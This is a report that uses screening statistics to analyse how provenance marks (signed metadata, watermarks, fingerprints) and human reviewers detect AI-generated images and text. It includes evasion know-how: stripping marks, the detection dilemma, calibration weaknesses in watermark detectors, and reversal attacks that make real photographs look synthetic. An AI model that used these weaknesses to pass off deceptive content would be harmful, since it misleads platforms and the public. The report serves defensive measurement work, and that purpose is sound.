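# Combining Incomplete Provenance Detection with Human Review to Find Synthetic Content

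## What provenance marks, human review and screening measures are

Synthetic content is images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. All other content is authentic. The term refers only to origin, so a real photograph with a false caption is still authentic. Platforms, news organisations and fraud investigators often need to tell the two apart. A provenance check looks for a mark, which is any machine-readable sign of AI origin attached to an item. A classifier is software that assesses the content alone and needs no mark. A human reviewer examines the item and decides whether it is synthetic.

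Each of these layers misses some synthetic items and wrongly flags some authentic ones, so organisations tend to use several together. It is hard to predict how well the combination works from how well each layer works alone. Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades in medical screening, where everybody gets a cheap test and a few then get an expensive one. Most of their arithmetic also applies here.

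### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprint registries

Signed metadata is a record of origin stored in the file alongside the content. The software that makes an image writes a short statement into the file, for example that AI generated it, when, and with which system, and signs the statement with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The best-known standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms. The standard is open, so any platform can build a reader for it. Because the record is separate from the pixels, a user can easily remove it before posting, which Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) describe in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* as a fundamental problem with C2PA. A user can also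 drop the record unintentionally by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it.

A watermark is a signal in the content that people do not notice but a detector can find. In an image it can be a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels; in text it can be a slight statistical bias in word choice. The company that runs the generator adds it during or just after generation. A watermark should still be detectable after some cropping or compression, whereas a digital signature should become invalid if anyone alters the file. As Susser and colleagues explain, the detector calculates how likely a pattern that strong would be in content with no watermark, and someone has to choose how low that probability must be for the detector to flag the content. Images, audio and video have plenty of room for the signal. Text has less, and computer code has less than a short story because there are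 fewer acceptable ways to write the next line.

Only people with access to a detector can read a watermark, and Susser and colleagues describe quite different arrangements at the big companies. Google keeps most technical details of its SynthID watermark secret but offers a detector that anyone can use. Meta reads its own and other companies' marks to label posts but has no public detector. OpenAI has a public tool that looks for C2PA metadata, SynthID and other, undisclosed watermarks. The companies have decent reasons for secrecy, since an attacker who can query a detector often enough may learn what defeats it, and with most current schemes anyone who has the detector also has the key for forging the mark.

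A fingerprint registry is a database in which the company that runs a generator stores a compact descriptor, or fingerprint, of each output, without changing the output itself. When somebody later submits a suspect image, the company computes its fingerprint and looks for a close match. Light editing should change the fingerprint only a little, and there is nothing in the file to strip out. But only the company, or whoever it allows to query the database, can do the lookup, and the database covers only that company's outputs. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a version of the idea in a footnote and notes that it had not been studied extensively. A registry entry is not strictly a mark, because it is not attached to the item, but a match serves the same purpose.

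### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

A valid mark is strong evidence that AI had a part in making an item, because very little else produces one. Somebody can forge a watermark, and a real photograph may carry a mark if the photographer retouched it with an AI tool, but marks don't usually get onto files in these ways.

A missing mark is harder to interpret because it can have many causes. The picture may have come from a camera, or from a generator that adds no marks, such as a model that somebody runs on their own computer. The generator may have added a mark that the file then lost in a screenshot or during upload, or that someone removed on purpose. The file may also still contain a watermark that the platform doesn't have the right detector to find.

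Two quantities help to separate these cases. Coverage (*c*) is the share of synthetic items that carried a mark when they were made. The read rate (*r*) is the share of those items whose mark survives editing and upload and is then detected by the check. A provenance check finds *c* × *r* of all synthetic items, so a missing mark is weak evidence that an item is not synthetic unless both quantities are high.

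A missing mark could be evidence that content is synthetic if authentic content were marked too, for instance by cameras that sign every photograph. Susser and colleagues explain that this would require a record on every item, synthetic or not, and websites everywhere that preserve the records and can read them. Without that, a platform that suspected every unmarked image would suspect nearly everything people post.

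Unmarked items are also unlikely to be a random sample of synthetic content, because somebody who wants to pass off an invented arrest as news has a reason to remove the mark that a hobbyist posting a picture of a dragon does not. In its commentary on the European rules, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) describes a bad actor who strips the marks from a deepfake (a synthetic image, recording or video that passes for a real person or event) and spreads it widely, leaving it unclear who is liable. The firm raises this as a legal problem, but it also affects detection, because a provenance check could find a respectable share of all synthetic images and a much smaller share of the harmful ones.

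### The European rules and the case for layers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as synthetic. The transparency obligations in Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An amending regulation gave providers whose systems were already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, so the rule now covers both old and new systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

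The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives the practical detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust (able to survive both ordinary editing and deliberate attack) and interoperable between companies. Signatories of the Code acknowledge that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four requirements.

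For images, audio, video and text inside a file format such as PDF or Word, the companies therefore commit to two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as text pasted into a message box, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, required for any text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The drafters accepted that watermarks may be less reliable in text, and companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and do not suffice on their own. Forensic detection, the Code's term for detection that needs no mark, is also optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough. A company may rely on a single technique if it can prove that the technique does at least as well as the combination.

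It makes sense to pair a robust watermark with signed metadata, as NIST suggested in 2024. The watermark is likely to stay on an image as it moves between platforms, and the metadata gives fuller information to anyone who still receives it. But both marks normally come from the same provider, so if that provider marks nothing, both are missing. Adding a second mark therefore raises the share of marked content that can be detected, but not the share of synthetic content that is marked. A legal duty to mark content can raise the latter, but only among providers who are subject to it and comply.

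Reading the marks is also piecemeal for now. Signed metadata has an established common standard, but watermarks do not. The European Commission's Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. Before then, a platform that wants to check for every watermark may have to query each company's detector separately. The Code also encourages platforms to preserve metadata when people upload files, but does not require it.

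NIST concludes that none of the techniques is a complete solution by itself. For uses where errors could do serious harm, such as election security or investigations of child abuse imagery, it suggests defence in depth, an information security term for using several different barriers against one threat. For example, if an image never had a provenance mark, a platform can still run a classifier on it or ask a person to look at it.

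Human review here means that a person judges whether an item is synthetic. (In the AI Act, it means an editor's check of AI-written text before publication, which can exempt the publisher from labelling the text.) A reviewer doesn't need a provenance mark and can consider context that a watermark detector doesn't use, such as the account that posted an image. But the job is getting harder, as signatories of the European Commission's Code acknowledge in its first recital. It is also slow. At ten seconds an image, reviewing a million images would take about 350 eight-hour shifts.

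### Screening and its basic measures

Medicine has the same problem of cost. A breast cancer screening programme offers every woman a mammogram, which is quick and fairly cheap, and calls back only those with a suspicious result for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The first test can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a final diagnosis. On a platform, the provenance check is the natural first test because software can look for marks on every upload, and human review is the more expensive second test.

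In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a platform receives 1,000,000 images a day. Two per cent of them, or 20,000, are synthetic, and the other 980,000 are authentic. Coverage is 0.60, so 12,000 of the synthetic images had a mark when they were made. The read rate is 0.75, so the provenance check catches 9,000 of those. It misses the other 11,000 synthetic images, of which 8,000 never had a mark and 3,000 had one that did not survive or that the check failed to detect. It also wrongly flags one in every thousand authentic images, or 980 a day. The platform's human reviewers flag 70% of the synthetic images they see and wrongly flag 10% of the authentic ones.

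For the provenance check alone, a day looks like this:

| | Synthetic | Authentic | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 980 | 9,980 |
| Not flagged | 11,000 | 979,020 | 990,020 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of synthetic items that a layer flags, here 9,000 / 20,000 = 0.45, which equals *c* × *r*. Specificity (Sp) is the share of authentic items that the layer does not flag, here 979,020 / 980,000 = 0.999. The false-positive rate is 1 − Sp = 0.001. Each measure uses only one column, so a change in the number of synthetic images does not by itself alter any of them.

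The base rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of items entering a layer that are synthetic. Here it is 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%. It depends on what reaches the layer. If the platform sent its reviewers only the images that the provenance check had passed, 11,000 of those 990,020 images would be synthetic, a base rate of 1.1%.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged items that are in fact synthetic. From the top row, it is 9,000 / 9,980, or about 90%. So roughly one flag in ten is wrong, even though the check wrongly flags only one authentic image in a thousand. People often confuse PPV with the false-positive rate, which is the share of authentic images that are flagged. PPV also depends on the base rate, and it falls as synthetic content becomes rarer.

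The same table shows that finding a mark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. An image picked at random has a 2% chance of being synthetic. If the check flags the image, that chance rises to 90%. If the check passes it, the chance falls by a little under half, to 1.1%.

### Where the medical comparison strains

The table would work the same way for a blood test, but its numbers would come from a different source and stay accurate for a different length of time.

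The provenance check is an unusual first test. Doctors usually want an initial screen that misses few cases, and they accept false alarms because a better test will sort them out. The invented platform's check, with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.999, misses many synthetic images but raises few false alarms. Most of its errors are among the images it passes, which is a reason to send reviewers some of those as well as the flagged ones.

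The provenance check also looks for a mark that a company added deliberately. Its sensitivity can therefore rise sharply when a popular generator starts marking its output, or fall sharply when users move to one that does not, even if the platform's own software stays the same.

The bigger difference from screening for tumours with mammograms is that the people who make content react to the test. Someone running a fraud with synthetic images has every reason to find out what the platform detects and work around it. Susser and colleagues discuss a "detection dilemma" from earlier research, in which a detection tool becomes less effective as it becomes more widely available, because people learn how to get past it. A tool's measured sensitivity may therefore overstate how much synthetic content it will catch a few months later.

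Susser and colleagues compare watermark detection to wastewater testing, which public health agencies use to measure how much of a disease is present in a community without learning who has it. Watermarks could similarly help a media platform estimate how much of its content is synthetic. A weak or easily broken signal is good enough for an overall estimate, and evading detection on one image is much easier than disabling watermarks at scale. This approach could track changes in the base rate, but only for generators that add watermarks, so an estimate of all synthetic content would need an allowance for the rest. It is less useful to a moderator deciding about one particular photograph.

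The table requires every image to be either synthetic or not, but AI-edited photographs often do not fit clearly in either column. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exempt standard editing and minor alterations from the marking duty, such as removing red-eye, blurring faces, making small colour corrections and turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one. Edits that require a mark include replacing a face, changing someone's body shape, and removing a person from a scene in a way that changes its meaning. Lightening or darkening a picture is exempt as an ordinary correction, but requires a mark when it is extreme enough to change the picture's message. Content that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic if the AI's part goes beyond the exemptions, and the Commission says that whether an alteration is substantial must be assessed case by case.

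Susser and colleagues report that Meta reversed its first labelling policy after users complained that it labelled real photographs that had some AI retouching as if AI had made the whole image.

The definition of synthetic content can change the error rates substantially. Suppose that 10,000 of the images the invented platform counts as authentic are photographs retouched with AI, and that 500 of the 980 false flags fall on them. If the platform counts all 10,000 as synthetic instead, PPV rises from 90% to 95% and sensitivity drops from 45% to 32%, even though the software flags exactly the same images. To compare its error rates from month to month, a platform has to decide in advance which edits count as synthetic and keep to that definition.

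## Measuring how much the provenance check catches

The share of synthetic images whose marks the provenance check finds is coverage times read rate, *c* × *r*. The check can also flag an image that never had a mark, but only by mistake, at some small rate *f*. The layer's full sensitivity is therefore

Se = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

On the invented platform, *f* is about 0.001, so the last term adds 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or about eight images a day correctly flagged by accident among the 8,000 that never had a mark. Without that term, Se = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

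Because *r* cannot exceed 1, sensitivity cannot exceed coverage. If the platform bought software that found 99% of all marks, sensitivity would rise to 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594. The check would still miss 8,120 synthetic images a day, about two in five, and 8,000 of those would have no mark to detect.

A developer's detection rate usually covers fewer steps than *r* does. The read rate of 0.75 could arise because 90% of marks survive until upload, the platform has a suitable detector for 85% of the surviving marks, and the detectors respond to 98% of those (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.75). A laboratory test of a detector measures the 98% response rate and perhaps partly accounts for the 90% survival rate.

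Raising coverage by ten percentage points would add 0.075 to the platform's sensitivity, catching 1,500 more images a day, while raising the read rate by ten points would add 0.06, catching 1,200 more. But the platform can work on its own read rate, whereas coverage depends mostly on other companies.

### Coverage

To measure coverage, a platform has to test which generators add marks and weight each generator by its share of the synthetic images that people upload. It can't measure coverage from the files it receives, because an image that lost its mark looks the same as one that never had one.

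Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked 50 widely used image generators for machine-readable marking. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They then searched the files for metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could obtain, and read each system's documentation and any public code. They found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems (38%).

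The headline number slightly overstates how well systems marked their images in 2025. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of the images tested. Another 11 had metadata but no watermark that the researchers could find, so their marks were easy to lose. However, the count would have missed any watermark that a company kept secret.

Marking varied a lot by type of system. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own apps marked their images, but only two of the ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and three of the 15 apps that put their own brand on somebody else's model did. A model developer's watermark often did not carry over to other apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark of Stability AI or Black Forest Labs in many of the apps built on those companies' models.

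For this reason, covering 38% of systems doesn't mean covering 38% of images. The ten companies with their own models were a fifth of the sample, but they include the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini and may well produce most of the images. If they produced 80% of the images, and the systems within each group were equally popular, coverage would be 0.80 × 8/10 + 0.20 × 11/40, or about 70%. This reasoning makes the running example's 0.60 plausible but doesn't confirm it.

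Marking has spread since then, though it is hard to say by how much. In June 2026, shortly before Article 50 applied, *AI Watermarking* (2026), a paper comparing policy debates with technical capabilities, still described the practice as "limited but growing" and most common among image models. It also noted that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but decided not to deploy it. By the autumn, according to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had an opt-in text watermark for API customers, called textGrain, and was rolling it out to its coding tool, Codex, in the European Union. The same paper reports that Google and Anthropic use the SynthID text watermark in Gemini and Claude.

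For images, OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID, and Meta embeds its own watermark, Content Seal, according to a review of detectors by the broadcasters' association EBU (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the count of 50 generators since August, so there is no comparable figure for coverage under the new rules.

The provenance check may not catch close to 100% of synthetic images. Article 50 requires companies that offer a generative system to mark its output, but Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that this obligation does not extend to companies that only publish a model for other people to run. Images generated before a company began marking also stay in circulation, and no provenance detector will recognise them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit, so a platform can't simply rely on a company's word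 about its marking.

A platform can roughly estimate its own coverage by dividing the provenance check's sensitivity by its read rate. To measure sensitivity, the platform collects synthetic images whose origin it has established in some other way, such as the uploader's admission or a fact-checker's investigation, and counts how many the check had flagged. If the check flagged 450 of 1,000, sensitivity is about 0.45. If the read rate in a separate test is 0.75, coverage is about 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The sample must exclude images the platform knows are synthetic only because they had a mark, since those would push the estimate up.

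Coverage is probably lower than average among harmful images, because people who intend to deceive can choose tools that don't add marks. This takes little skill. Rijsbosch and colleagues picked most of their systems from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and most of those systems produced images with no detectable mark. Suppose 1,000 of the platform's 20,000 synthetic images a day are meant to deceive, and only 20% of those came from a generator that adds marks. At the usual read rate, the check would catch 150 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of 0.15, even if its overall sensitivity stayed at 0.45. The real figure could be lower, since some of these people will also remove marks. Their images may also be the ones that reviewers miss.

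A platform that mainly cares about fraud or election deepfakes should therefore estimate coverage from confirmed cases of that kind, even if it has only a few dozen.

### Read rate

The most useful public evidence on read rates comes from Indicator, a publication for people who investigate online deception. In a March 2026 audit, its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the items. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

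These rates reflect more than whether platforms can read the marks. Meta's tool did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to its output, so some failures belong under coverage. A platform might also detect a mark and not show a label. Both effects make the labelling rate lower than the true read rate. However, the reporter uploaded the files directly, which makes the rate higher than it would be in ordinary use, where many synthetic images first pass through a messaging app or another social network and may lose the mark at each step.

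Even so, the running example's read rate of 0.75 is higher than any in the audit. With coverage of 0.60, a read rate of 0.67 would give a sensitivity of 0.40, and a read rate of 0.14 would give 0.08.

Whether an item got a label depended on how the reporter had made it, which device they uploaded it from and where they posted it. A single average can therefore hide an upload route where nearly every mark disappears, and a platform that finds such a route may be able to fix it. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of items than in Indicator's first audit the previous October, and Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently.

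In August 2026, when the European and Californian rules took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined the companies' own detectors, running 243 tests across 13 large providers. A company's own content should be the easiest for it to detect, since it knows exactly what mark it added. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. In July, according to EBU, Reuters found that Meta's new public detector missed some of Meta's own images after an ordinary edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview.

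Laboratory results for watermarks look much better. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports a detection rate above 99% for Google's SynthID image watermark after common edits. Dao and colleagues detected three other image watermarks at least 99.9% of the time in a mix of untouched and compressed images. Detection rates are lower in harder tests. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, who work at a provenance company, tested openly available methods on altered copies of the same images. Together, watermarks and fingerprints identified 69% of the copies.

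Most of the gap between 99% in the laboratory and 67% on the best platforms probably arises before detection, when a file loses its metadata or the platform lacks the right detector. Making a detector public doesn't necessarily give platforms a usable one. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the public detector bars bulk queries, which a platform with a million images a day has to make.

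A platform can measure its own read rate much as Indicator did. It generates images with the popular tools, confirms that each file has a readable mark, uploads the files by the usual routes (sending some through other apps first), and counts how many the check flags. The confirmation, which Indicator's method lacked, keeps gaps in coverage from lowering the measured rate. With 400 images and a true read rate of 0.75, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The images should match the mix of generators and routes among real uploads, or the platform should reweight the results to match it.

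Read rates may rise in 2027. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms from that January to check posts for standard provenance data and, where technically feasible, to retain it.

### False alarms on unmarked content

The running example gives the provenance check a specificity of 0.999. Demonstrating this takes thousands of unmarked images. If the true false-positive rate were 0.001, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* independent unmarked images would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 2.5% only when *n* reaches about 3,688. Kazempourradi and colleagues use this calculation to set the standard for their own tests, because with fewer images, even a test with no false flags cannot establish a rate below one in a thousand at the usual 95% confidence level.

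The benchmark had only 85 unmarked images, but the standard detectors for the several variants of TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of them. On the invented platform, even the lower rate would produce about 58,000 false flags a day instead of 980.

The fault lies largely in the rule for deciding what counts as a detection. A watermark like TrustMark contains a message, a string of bits, and the standard detector checks whether the image yields any valid message. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the particular message that ought to be there. If an unmarked image yields random bits, the probability that at least *k* of *n* bits match a given message is

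P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. For a 16-bit message with every bit correct, this is 1 in 65,536, or about 15 false flags a day on the platform. Longer messages can push the rate far lower and still tolerate a few damaged bits. The platform has to know what message to expect, though, so this works best when a generator's company writes the same identifier into every image.

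Adding detectors also adds false alarms. A platform that runs ten companies' detectors, each with an independent false-positive rate of 0.001, will wrongly flag about 1% of authentic images, or nearly 9,800 a day, which is more than the 9,000 synthetic images the check catches. For the combined false-positive rate to stay at 0.001, each detector's rate would have to be about 0.0001.

The formula for matching bits assumes that unmarked images yield random bits, but the bits from real images are not quite random. Dao and colleagues show in their November 2026 paper that this difference can matter a good deal.

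#### One key or the average key

A watermark detector uses a secret key *k*, and FPR(*k*) is the share of unmarked content it flags with that key. Developers often advertise a false-positive rate α, say 1%, which guarantees only that the average of FPR(*k*) over all the keys a company might have drawn is at most α. But a company normally draws one key and uses it on everything, so its users need FPR(*k*) to be at most α for that key.

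Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The false positive rate averages 1% across keys, as advertised, but a company that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag a tenth of human writing for as long as it used that key.

Bad keys arise because unmarked content shares patterns. One simple text watermark uses the key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and its detector counts the favoured ones. If a key favours the nouns that often follow "the", nearly every English text will score high. Other keys will have the opposite bias, so the average across keys is still correct. Image detectors have a similar problem when the bits they extract from ordinary pictures tend to follow a particular pattern.

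To see how common this is, Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each of several text and image watermarks and ran the detectors on collections of up to 10,000 unmarked items. They aimed to flag 1% of these items and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5%. With the theoretical thresholds, every watermark had bad keys on some kinds of content. The share of bad keys on each watermark's worst collection ranged from 4.3% for VideoSeal, an image watermark, to 17.1% for GaussMark, a text watermark. Basing the favoured words on the previous four tokens instead of one removed almost all the bad keys on ordinary text, but not on code. It also makes the watermark easier to lose in editing.

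#### Calibration on the wrong content

The usual remedy is to calibrate the threshold. The company runs the detector with its actual key on a large sample of unmarked content, then sets the threshold so that only 1% of the sample exceeds it. This deals with the bad-key problem as long as the content people later submit resembles the sample. When Dao and colleagues calibrated on one part of a collection of web text and tested on another, almost no bad keys remained.

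On other kinds of text the guarantee broke down, most severely for the main published SynthID text detector. That detector has no theoretical threshold to fall back on, so it depends entirely on calibration. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on web text, its average rates over the 1,000 keys were:

| Unmarked text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|
| More of the same web text | 1.1% |
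| Wikipedia | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% |
| Company emails | 10.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% |
| Python code | 34.1% |

For the last four kinds of text, all 1,000 keys were bad, so drawing another key would not have helped. When the researchers calibrated on one year's web pages and tested on a later year's, this detector's performance also deteriorated faster than that of any other detector.

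The problem was much smaller for images. After calibration on everyday photographs, up to 40% of keys for one watermark, Tree-Ring, were bad on chest X-rays, but the average false-positive rate there was still only 1.5%. The risk is lower for a platform that screens images than for a company that screens code or legal documents. The platform should still measure false positives separately for the main kinds of image it receives, such as photographs, screenshots, scans and drawings.

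#### A stricter threshold

For detectors with a theoretical threshold, Dao and colleagues recommend making the threshold much stricter. If the target is α, the detector should flag an item only when the probability of a signal at least that strong in unmarked content is at most α²/4. For a target of 1%, the limit is 0.0025%.

At the stricter threshold, the average false-positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%. If more than 0.5% of keys had a rate above 0.5%, those keys alone would push the average above 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%. So at most one key in 200 has a false-positive rate above 0.5%. The chance of drawing such a key, plus the chance that any other key wrongly flags a given item, is at most 1%. The argument does not depend on what the content looks like, so it also applies to unfamiliar material, as long as the theoretical average holds for that material.

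In the tests, the stricter threshold left no bad keys for any watermark it could be applied to, but it made the detector miss more marked items. For the three image watermarks, detection fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an image platform would lose little by using the stricter threshold. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the drop ranged from nothing measurable for textGrain to ten points for GaussMark, which fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. Detection falls more for shorter texts because they contain less of the signal.

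The method does not work for the calibrated SynthID text detector because that detector lacks the theoretical probability the method relies on. Calibrating it to 0.0025% would take about 40,000 passages for each key, and the calibration would still hold only for text similar to those passages.

Dao and colleagues could not test the detectors that companies run. OpenAI's is not public, so they rebuilt textGrain from its technical report. For SynthID they used the published detector, and they suspect but cannot confirm that Google deploys a version of it. Google may calibrate on a wider range of text or use a far stricter threshold. The 34% for Python code therefore applies to the published method and may differ for Google's own service. It is still a good reason to ask a vendor what content it calibrated on.

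### Conflicting signals and reversal attacks

So far this report has treated the check as having only two results, flagged and not flagged. In practice it may have to reconcile several signals. An image might contain a readable watermark but no metadata, or have metadata that no longer matches the picture.

Young and colleagues analysed a system that combines signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint registry. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the company generates and signs each image on its own secure servers and the three records refer to one another. After allowing for errors and attacks, they identified 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 justified high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed and that its record was unaltered.

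In all 20, either the signed metadata is present and matches the file exactly, or the watermark leads to a stored copy of the metadata that matches it exactly. A fingerprint match alone is never enough, because different images can have similar fingerprints. A watermark alone is also not enough if the image has changed since signing.

The figure of 20 out of 60 counts combinations without weighting them by how often each occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files, for now, to have no usable signal. High confidence is also a stricter standard than screening needs. A surviving watermark is enough to flag an image that the platform shrank on upload, even though the file no longer matches its signed record. The study recommends showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the weaker signals for investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence.

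The study also describes reversal attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In one example, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI edited part of the picture. A platform that reads only the watermark, or reduces the record to an "AI-generated" label, then discredits the real photograph even though all the software has worked as designed.

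Tests on ordinary authentic images will not show how often this happens, because the attacker chooses which photographs to target. Specificity could be 0.999 across all uploads but much lower for pictures of a disputed protest or a politician's misconduct. Young and colleagues suggest showing where the image was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that a person can judge whether the change matters. This requires the platform to keep the full record when someone uploads the file.

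## Measuring how well human reviewers detect synthetic content

Human reviewers can catch some of the 11,000 synthetic images a day that the hypothetical platform's provenance check misses. In the running example, reviewers who don't see a machine's result have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Published experiments suggest that these figures are too high for most untrained people, although results vary enormously with the viewers and the items.

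### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from their tendency to favor one answer. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how artificial each image looks, which we can treat as a score. Synthetic images score higher on average than photographs, but the scores overlap because some photographs look odd and some synthetic images look ordinary. The reviewer picks a threshold and flags every image that scores above it.

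Discrimination, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, shows where the reviewer puts the threshold. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width,

*d*′ = *z*(Se) − *z*(1 − Sp)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(Se) + *z*(1 − Sp)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An even-handed reviewer has a *c* of zero. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards "authentic", and a negative value means a lean towards "synthetic". For the platform's reviewers, *z*(0.70) = 0.52 and *z*(0.10) = −1.28, so *d*′ is about 1.8 and *c* about 0.4.

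Three reviewers could all have that *d*′ and still produce quite different results:

| Reviewer's leaning | Se | Sp | Accuracy on a half-and-half test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Towards "authentic" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Even-handed | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Towards "synthetic" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80% |

If a manager tells the first reviewer to be more suspicious, that reviewer may start to perform like the third, catching 20 more of every 100 synthetic images but also wrongly flagging 20 more of every 100 authentic ones. The reviewer needs a higher *d*′ to gain sensitivity without losing specificity.

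Warnings can make people more suspicious of videos without making them better at telling which are fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people in the UK five videos of the actor Tom Cruise, one of them a deepfake. They warned one group that at least one video was fake. Just 21.6% of that group selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

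Reviewers' threshold for calling content synthetic can also drift. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, followed a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Over about a year, the members became more willing to answer "AI". They wrongly flagged a growing share of real posts but seem to have caught more of the synthetic ones, so overall accuracy did not change significantly, and a platform that tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift.

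A badly placed threshold can offset an advantage in discrimination. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on the same portraits. One model, Claude Fable 5, had a *d*′ of 3.4, against about 2.4 for adults in their twenties. But it labelled portraits as AI-generated so readily that it flagged 23% of the real photographs, and its balanced score was no better than that of the young adults.

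### Why accuracy is a poor input

Most experiments use roughly equal numbers of synthetic and authentic items and report the share of correct answers. In the table above, the first and third reviewers both score 80%, but for every 10,000 authentic images, the first wrongly flags 1,000 and the third wrongly flags 3,000. On a platform where 98% of images are authentic, this difference matters far more than a few points of accuracy.

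Accuracy also depends on what share of the items are synthetic. If 2% of the images were synthetic, the first reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the third 70%, while someone who never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports a survey experiment in which 1,276 people classified images, audio and video in a setting that imitated a social media feed. Their overall accuracy was 51.2%, but they were right about only 38.8% of the items containing synthetic media, compared with 64.6% of the fully authentic ones. They therefore flagged 39% of the first group and 35% of the second as synthetic, so their flags were almost no help in telling the two apart. Using 0.51 as both sensitivity and specificity would overstate both the number of synthetic items caught and the number of false flags by more than 30%.

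### What pooled studies find

The largest pooled analysis, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), covers 56 papers and 86,155 participants. It also circulated under the title *As good as chance*.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
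| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance level. But the intervals are wide, and the one for audio is compatible with anything from worse than guessing to fairly good detection. The data do not establish that synthetic audio is easier for people to detect than synthetic text.

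Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. They found 56.1% accuracy, which they judged to be above chance, and better performance on real faces than on synthetic ones. The two analyses disagree about whether people perform better than chance, but this makes little practical difference because a reviewer with 56% accuracy misclassifies 44 of every 100 test items.

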